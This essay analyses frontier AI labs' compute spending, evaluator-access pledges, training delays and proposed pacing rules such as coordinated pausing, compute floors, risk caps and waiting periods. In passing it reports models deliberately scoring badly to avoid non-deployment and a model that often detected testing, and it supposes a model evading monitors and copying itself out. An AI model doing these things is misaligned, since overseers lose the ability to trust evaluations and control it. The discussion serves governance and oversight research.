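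OpenAI gave its fullest response that summer, after US senators asked whether it would honour the commitment. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had committed at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team's work. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which introduced the team and the compute together. It also makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI decides which of its projects count as safety work. OpenAI does not seem to have published figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

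Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, its capabilities work would not have been limited for long, because a company can meet a fixed allocation for safety by buying more chips. The promise covered 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, safety work would get 20. Once the company had 1,000 units, the same 20 would be 2 per cent of the total, and capabilities teams could have most of the other 980.

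An access pledge could help in a dispute like this one. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's compute records and an agreed definition of safety work could have reported each year whether the company was on track.

### OpenAI's projections through 2030

According to press reports, OpenAI expected in early 2026 to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. The reported figure rose to $750 billion in July and $856 billion in September, about 43 per cent more than the first figure. In those months OpenAI also paused some of its RL training, held back its largest planned run and promised evaluators employee-like access.

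These are projections, and OpenAI can change them. In late 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The later $600 billion plan was much smaller, although it covered a shorter period. Press reports linked the lower figure to doubts about whether revenue could support the spending, not to safety. The September projection is also a poor test of the access pledge, because OpenAI had probably prepared most of it before Altman made his promise on 12 September.

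### Anthropic's $900 billion

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence, because it lists signed contracts. Its table of contractual obligations was blank in five confidential amendments and in the first public version of 26 October, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, listing total commitments of $895.4 billion. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements without a fixed price.

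Anthropic could leave some of its largest contracts with named suppliers more easily than others. The table combines the exit terms from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) with the later amounts from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | No, except on default |
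| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google; the minimum is due regardless of use |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon; the minimum is due regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
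| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as missed delivery; Anthropic pays only for capacity it receives |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda does not secure its site in time; otherwise only after a breach or missed delivery |

Much of this growth came before the September pledge. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. Between then and the October filing, the company signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments, including leases.

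Some of the growth probably came after the pledge. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the Google commitment rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. The deal with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also grew. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put its cost at $1.25 billion a month. By October, after several new and amended agreements, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It is unclear how much of that increase Anthropic agreed to after 12 September, but there is no sign that the pledge stopped it from ordering more.

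### Why a late run need not leave chips idle

A company that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them saves almost nothing by leaving them idle. It therefore has an incentive to use them for anything that brings in some revenue or teaches its researchers something, even when it has postponed the work it ordered them for.

Anthropic has many uses for its chips besides training. It told investors that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more than it can supply. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from services that cost about $2.4 billion to run, so moving chips from training to paying customers could be very profitable. Anthropic could also use them for the smaller-scale research that continued during its six-week pretraining delay.

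In a hypothetical case, a company rents 10,000 chips and plans to use 6,000 of them for a pretraining run. It postpones the run by six weeks and meanwhile assigns 4,000 of those chips to customers and 2,000 to small experiments. The run starts late, but the company uses as many chips as before. If another 3,000 chips arrive during the delay, its total compute goes up, and it can make the run larger than planned. To reduce compute, it would have to switch chips off, cancel a contract or order fewer chips for later.

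Delaying a training run can slow a company even though it uses just as much compute, because the chips may be less useful when reassigned to other work. Researchers may learn less from small experiments than they would have from the postponed run, and a cluster built for training may serve customers inefficiently.

A fall in demand might for a time lead to more training. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic will be paying for idle computers if capacity arrives before customers want it. Researchers could then use those computers for training at little extra cost. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the company's warning that slower growth could strain its finances, because most of its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

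However, Anthropic could have afforded to leave part of its capacity idle for six weeks if it had thought this would make its models safer. At the end of September, it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, well above the $70.7 billion due over the following year.

### The contracted cost of six weeks

According to the prospectus, $70.7 billion in compute payments is due in the year to 30 September 2027. Spread evenly, that comes to roughly $8.1 billion for six weeks (70.7 × 42/365). The true figure for mid-November to January is probably lower, because payments increase as suppliers deliver more capacity.

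A second estimate uses Anthropic's actual spending. In the third quarter, the company spent about $9.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58 per cent of its revenue of just under $17 billion. At that rate, six weeks cost about $4.5 billion ($9.8 billion × 42/92 days).

Neither figure measures what Anthropic saved or lost by delaying pretraining, because both cover all its compute, including the chips that serve customers, and Anthropic had to pay for most of that compute anyway. The delay's cost is the difference between what the postponed run would have been worth on time and the value of what the chips produced instead. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays", but he did not give an amount.

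Compute spending can also rise while a company holds back some training. Anthropic spent $9.8 billion on compute between July and September, more than the $8.95 billion it spent in the previous six months, although it paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer. Part of the rise reflects higher prices, since $5.0 billion went on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, so the number of chips grew less than spending did.

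### What Anthropic told investors about delays

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic warned in the risk section of its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which describes an earlier draft, reported that new models drive customers' use and spending, and that Anthropic said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

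The November amendment added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which, according to Rijo, would trigger extra safety rules. Those rules could conceivably delay a model, although the warning does not mention a cap on compute. In October, the Federal Trade Commission also demanded information about the safety of Anthropic's products. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that the resulting scrutiny could delay launches.

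Companies write risk sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that safety might delay a model is weak evidence that Anthropic plans to accept such delays. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the October filing that the company would embed evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The filing is some evidence against this, because it disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen without waiting for anyone else. The compute figures fit his view better, since Anthropic reported no plan to reduce its purchases, whether or not its rivals reduced theirs.

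Anthropic's shareholders may be less of an obstacle to caution than its contracts with Google and Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also weigh the public interest against its investors' returns. Its leaders could therefore accept lower profits for safety, but the company would still owe Google and Amazon the contracted minimums.

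### How the company divides its compute

A lab's total compute spending does not show how it uses its compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent. Anthropic does not disclose how much of that larger share goes to, say, pretraining or safety tests, so it could halve or double its pretraining compute without changing the totals that investors see.

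Anthropic has published figures showing that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development and 12 per cent of its compute for AI-driven research and development, according to The Indian Express. The figures rely on Anthropic's own definition of safety, and the company has not promised to maintain or raise those shares. Neither share is directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent, which applied to all the compute OpenAI had secured by a certain date. If a promise required Anthropic to give safety 20 per cent of its research and development compute, the share left for everything else would fall from 94 to 80 per cent.

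Spending also responds slowly to a change of plan. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it decided in September 2026 to order fewer chips, deliveries might not fall until some time between September 2027 and March 2028. Short-term compute, which made up about half of the third-quarter bill, is more flexible. To use less compute soon, Anthropic could stop renewing its short-term deals, or give SpaceXAI notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Either step would show up in its accounts within months, but Anthropic might also take it because cheaper chips had become available.

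## How analysts explain the gap, and what they propose

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders see parts of their training but still make their own decisions about compute, training runs and release dates. Analysts disagree about why. Amodei thinks access has to come before limits, while others blame competition. Some sceptics suspect talk of slowing down is mostly for show. Others think outside testing matters little unless it can block a release. Since 2023, researchers and company leaders have proposed ways to tie outside access to real limits.

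### Access before limits

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". Rivals that agree to slow down need a way to check on each other. On this view, the companies promised access before limits because they needed access first. The limits come later in Amodei's three-step plan.

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, supports much of this argument. Its *How to pace the US frontier* relies on embedded auditors to enforce most of its proposed limits, and recommends choosing the auditors and settling their access in advance. The group also suggests that if every company trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down in small steps, each responding to the others. It admits that this would be fragile, since the race could restart if one company stopped cooperating.

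But limits don't require perfect verification. The same post argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no further preparation. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to check how companies used their compute. Anthropic also postponed its pretraining without proof that anyone else would do the same. Access would make it much easier for rivals who distrust each other to keep an agreement, but the lack of it doesn't explain why companies have set themselves so few limits.

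### The price of slowing down alone

Rodriguez gives a simpler explanation in her podcast for 80,000 Hours. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all the companies think a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to be the first to slow down.

Rodriguez expects a pause to set a company back further as AI takes over AI research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. But if a competitor's automated researchers made progress four times as fast, the same pause would put OpenAI behind by what is now four months of progress. Rodriguez concludes that somebody has to set rules for all the companies at once.

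Many of the companies' own staff feel this pressure. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

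Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. By one count, based on LinkedIn staff figures, the signatories included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and its DeepMind division. xAI was absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but objected strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a great good that needs only a little extra care.

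The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies find it hard to slow down alone, though competition is also a convenient excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026 without a joint agreement, so a company can slow down alone for a short time. Zvi argues that companies could also move more people and compute into safety work out of self-interest, because they underinvest in it even by their own standards.

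Amodei adds that competition can reward caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". This seems to work better for evaluator access than for delays. Altman matched the evaluator pledge on the day Amodei made it, because a company can copy such a pledge without falling behind its competitors. At the time of writing, no competitor had announced plans to match Anthropic's six-week delay, and a company that declined stood to gain time.

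### Talk that costs nothing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, treated Anthropic's June 2026 call for an option to pause as empty talk. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company gives up nothing until the option is used. It can look responsible by asking for one and, if the government never provides it, carry on as before.

Some readers took the same view of Amodei's September essay. Alberto describes reactions ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to calls to stop the technology entirely. Outlook India noted the awkward timing, since Anthropic had already filed confidentially for a possible share sale. It also pointed out that xAI, whose owner had just agreed with Amodei, had raised $20 billion in a single round to speed up its work.

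Marcus was judging a call for an option to pause, three months before the access pledge and five months before Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, so his criticism cannot settle whether the pledge or the delay has any value. Anthropic made real sacrifices for both. It gave METR the right to publish findings that might embarrass it, and it moved dozens of technical employees away from capabilities work. Alberto chooses to accept Amodei's worries as sincere, because one can find the weaknesses in his plan without doubting his sincerity.

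Motives matter for predicting what a company will do once public attention moves on. On that question, Anthropic's removal of its pause clause is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the date of its share sale, because it shows the company will withdraw a commitment that has become too burdensome.

### Testing without a veto

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is more concerned with what happens after a bad result. He says the major companies already test their models before release and use outside testers, but that neither the tests nor an audit of them has to have any "teeth". A company can receive an alarming report, publish it and release the model the next morning.

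Mowshowitz also worries that companies would game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, California's AI transparency law, while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, prepare one document for the law and another "for real". He expects that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all game a required report if they wanted to.

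He welcomed the September pledge of access for outside evaluators, but he would go further and require a company to pause frontier training if it could not meet safety requirements.

Mowshowitz answers much of his own criticism when he says he values the voluntary risk reports because they often reveal things that are embarrassing for the companies, very alarming or both. Such findings can change what customers, legislators and other evaluators do. UK AISI's September account of Astra's simulated attacks, for example, informed people about the model but came too late to delay its release. A finding can affect a release date only if somebody attaches a consequence to it.

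### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) describes one way to do this. Whenever a frontier model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others with similar models would pause. They would contain and study the model, put safeguards in place, and resume only when it met a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

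During the pause, developers would stop current training runs on the failed model and similar ones, postpone planned runs and releases, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and withhold related research. The pause would be much broader than any halt in 2026.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions:

- With **voluntary pausing**, each company decides for itself under public pressure.
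- Under a **pausing agreement**, the companies sign a contract with penalties and decide together when to resume.
- With a **mutual auditor**, one outside organisation tests everybody's models, tells the companies when to pause and gives permission to restart.
- Under **legal requirements**, a regulator enforces the pause and decides when it ends.

They would eventually like a legal requirement, but thought the mutual auditor was close to the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept. At the time, they could name only one suitable organisation, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it already has part of the access a mutual auditor would need, but it has no contracts under which a failed test at one company would stop training at both.

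If METR had such contracts and found that an OpenAI model could evade its monitors and copy itself to outside computers, OpenAI would stop training the model. METR would alert Anthropic, which would stop work on anything similar. OpenAI would have less reason to hide the problem, because Anthropic would lose time too.

The scheme could fail in several ways. Developers might train models to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor examined. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 acknowledged such a difference. A leading company might trigger a false alarm to hold its rivals back, while a company further behind might welcome one as a chance to catch up. During a pause, researchers could also keep improving their methods on small models, then make a sudden leap when large training runs resumed. If a model were profitable enough, a company might break the contract and pay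 the penalty.

The hardest part is setting the threshold for a pause. In an expert survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent of the 51 respondents thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is easy to agree on this without defining "sufficiently", and Alaga and Schuett leave the definition to others.

### Rationing compute and research

AI Futures Project published four proposals about a week after the employee letter. The group wrote them quickly and calls them tentative, but they address compute more directly than any of the access pledges do. In each, the US government would set the limit and auditors with extensive access would check compliance.

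| Option | What auditors check | What stops | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | That all compute serves outside customers | Frontier training | Companies could generate training data in advance and use it later |
| Compute floors | Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research | Most capabilities research | Companies could present capabilities work as safety or customer work |
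| Older models only | That models helping with AI research are, say, nine months old | Use of newer models in AI research | Auditors might misjudge what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Independent estimates of catastrophic risk | Any activity that takes a company over the cap | Companies could put pressure on the assessors |

In the group's example of compute floors, a company devotes at least 70 per cent of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. This would be a large change. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

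To deter companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, the group would make them publish the results of research done with the safety compute, along with most of the code. If a company used those 2,500 chips to invent a better training method, its competitors would get the method for free. This is a clever way to avoid arguing over every project, but researchers might avoid testing their most valuable systems if they had to publish the code. The group would therefore start with a floor of about 5 per cent and let auditors approve some redactions.

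The group would add two bans to the customer floor, one on buying AI-generated data and one on any training on customers' data. Without them, a company could rent its chips to a friendly firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data back.

Percentages also don't limit total compute. If the company in the example doubled its fleet to 20,000 chips, it would have 1,000 for capabilities instead of 500. The government could respond by raising the floors, and the group wants it to measure the models' capabilities regularly so that it knows when to. Auditors would then also need to see test results for unreleased models and check that companies had not trained the models to do badly on purpose.

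Rodriguez discusses a different limit, a ceiling on the compute used to train any single model, which governments would raise slowly. Auditors could check compliance quite easily, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If they halved the compute needed for a given result, a company under an unchanged ceiling could train a model that would previously have needed twice the limit.

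In the long run, the group would prefer the risk cap. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and might require each company to keep it below 1 per cent a month. A company could meet the cap by using a safer design, withdrawing a misbehaving model from internal use or improving its monitoring, so it would have to slow down only if nothing else brought the risk low enough.

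If three companies each ran an independent 1 per cent monthly risk of an AI takeover for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 42 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The group acknowledges that this risk is high, and compares its monthly figure with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow. It chose 1 per cent as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, under the group's pessimistic assumptions.

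There is also little reason to trust anyone's estimate to within a percentage point. METR's published risk assessment of several companies gave no numerical probabilities. The group admits that the cap depends on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence and a government could use against a company it disliked. Compute floors are cruder, but a false figure for chip use is much easier to expose than a biased opinion about risk.

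### OpenAI's two yardsticks

Pachocki proposed capability thresholds in November 2026 that would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. For a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

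Take a text of four tokens. If a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. If a rule set the threshold at 3, the second model would have crossed it and the first would not. (Real tests use far longer texts, and these numbers are invented.)

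Perplexity is useful as a gate because developers can measure it throughout pretraining. Most tests of dangerous behaviour need a model that can already follow instructions and use tools. A perplexity threshold could stop a run earlier, before anyone had a finished model to release, steal or use internally.

Perplexity is a poor measure of danger by itself. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could also keep certain subjects out of the training data so that the model did badly on the test text, then add them later. Models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare unless the test corrects for the difference. These are good reasons to make perplexity only part of a threshold and to have an outside body keep the test text secret. A law or contract would still have to establish who runs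 the test and what the company must stop when a model crosses the threshold.

Within hours of Amodei's second essay on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. These limits would cap AI's capability, whereas Amodei mainly wants to control how fast it advances. A company could therefore reach the cap as quickly as it liked, and the cap would have no effect until its models were well past human ability.

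A model's intelligence would be hard to measure by then. If the best people score 95 out of 100 on a test, a model that scores 100 might be slightly better than they are or vastly better. Rodriguez notes that researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly after inferring that a high score would keep them from being deployed, and a cap on intelligence would create the same incentive. Because the proposed cap is "flexible", its effect would depend on who could change it. If OpenAI could, the cap would resemble the company's existing thresholds, whereas a cap controlled by a public authority might hold back a model that OpenAI wanted to build.

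OpenAI's earlier policy work had a similar weakness. Its June framework for governing frontier AI included preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the framework depended on. A government that adopted the framework as written would quickly remove state rules and then have to build most of their replacement.

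### Amodei's rules for Congress

Amodei has asked for steadily more regulation over the year. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

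Anthropic's accompanying framework would also make companies hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Accenture would presumably not qualify as Anthropic's independent evaluator, because Anthropic pays it and is its business partner. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework includes a rating and assignment system to stop "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient auditor.

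Under a confidential draft from October that Politico obtained, a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, and Amodei called its economic damage minimal. A regulator using these figures would therefore have to predict what a similar but more capable model might do, and a company could dispute the prediction.

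The November essay extends control from release to training. Amodei now proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators get employee-like access.
4. A waiting period limits the use of new models to build their successors.
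5. Companies may advance only as far as their safeguards allow.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the last principle would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, but under this principle a company would no longer be the only judge of whether its safeguards were good enough. The embedded evaluators would have a broader job than the White House accord's auditors, because they would assess whether the safeguards were adequate as well as whether they worked as described.

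The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, it would apply to a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which "limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). If a model finished training on 1 March, a 90-day wait would mean it could not be used to develop its successors until 30 May. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would end on 15 March, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said it could grow over time. Under the AI Futures Project's example of nine months, the wait would end on 1 December.

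The company could still use its previous model for research while it waited, so it would lose only the advantage of the new one. It could also spread a large improvement over several models, none "significantly" more capable than the last, or describe capabilities work as safety research if the law exempted safety work. An evaluator with access to internal logs could catch much of this, so the waiting period is one of the clearest examples of how access could support a limit.

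The power to block training depends more heavily on the quality of the tests. Rodriguez likes safety checkpoints because a company that can prove its model is safe would hardly have to wait. But Astra often detected that it was being tested, and no regulator could be sure that a clean result from such a model meant much. A checkpoint also stops a dangerous model only after it exists, when hackers could steal it.

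Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project is less worried about a temporary pause. It puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies paused, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

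### Antitrust law and the incumbents' advantage

AI companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. If Anthropic and Google agreed not to train larger models for three months, they would limit what they could offer customers. Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may not accept public benefit as a defence. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

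Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest several ways around the antitrust problem. Each company could make its own promise without discussing it with the others, or an independent auditor could pass on warnings so that competitors would not have to talk to each other. Governments could grant an exemption, as they have in other industries, or impose the limit by law, so that companies would not need an agreement. Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to access pledges, because letting in an evaluator does not restrict what a company sells. This is another reason why Altman could match Amodei's pledge in a day, while the proposed limits on progress were not adopted.

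A law creates a different problem, because the largest companies may help write it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's rules would let companies with "armies of lawyers" keep out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

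The first objection has some force for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, but much less for an ordinary start-up, since the June proposal covers only models above a compute threshold. A limit could also protect the leaders even if every company could afford the lawyers, because the company in front stays there if all of them must slow down equally. On the second objection, Amodei called in his June essay for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but did not explain how they would work. Simple rules about compute or waiting times would give officials less room for favouritism than a general power to decide which models are safe.

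Congress may take up these questions soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control the House and Senate from January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and argued that strict rules could help China catch up. Unless he changes his mind, supporters of a binding limit would need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.
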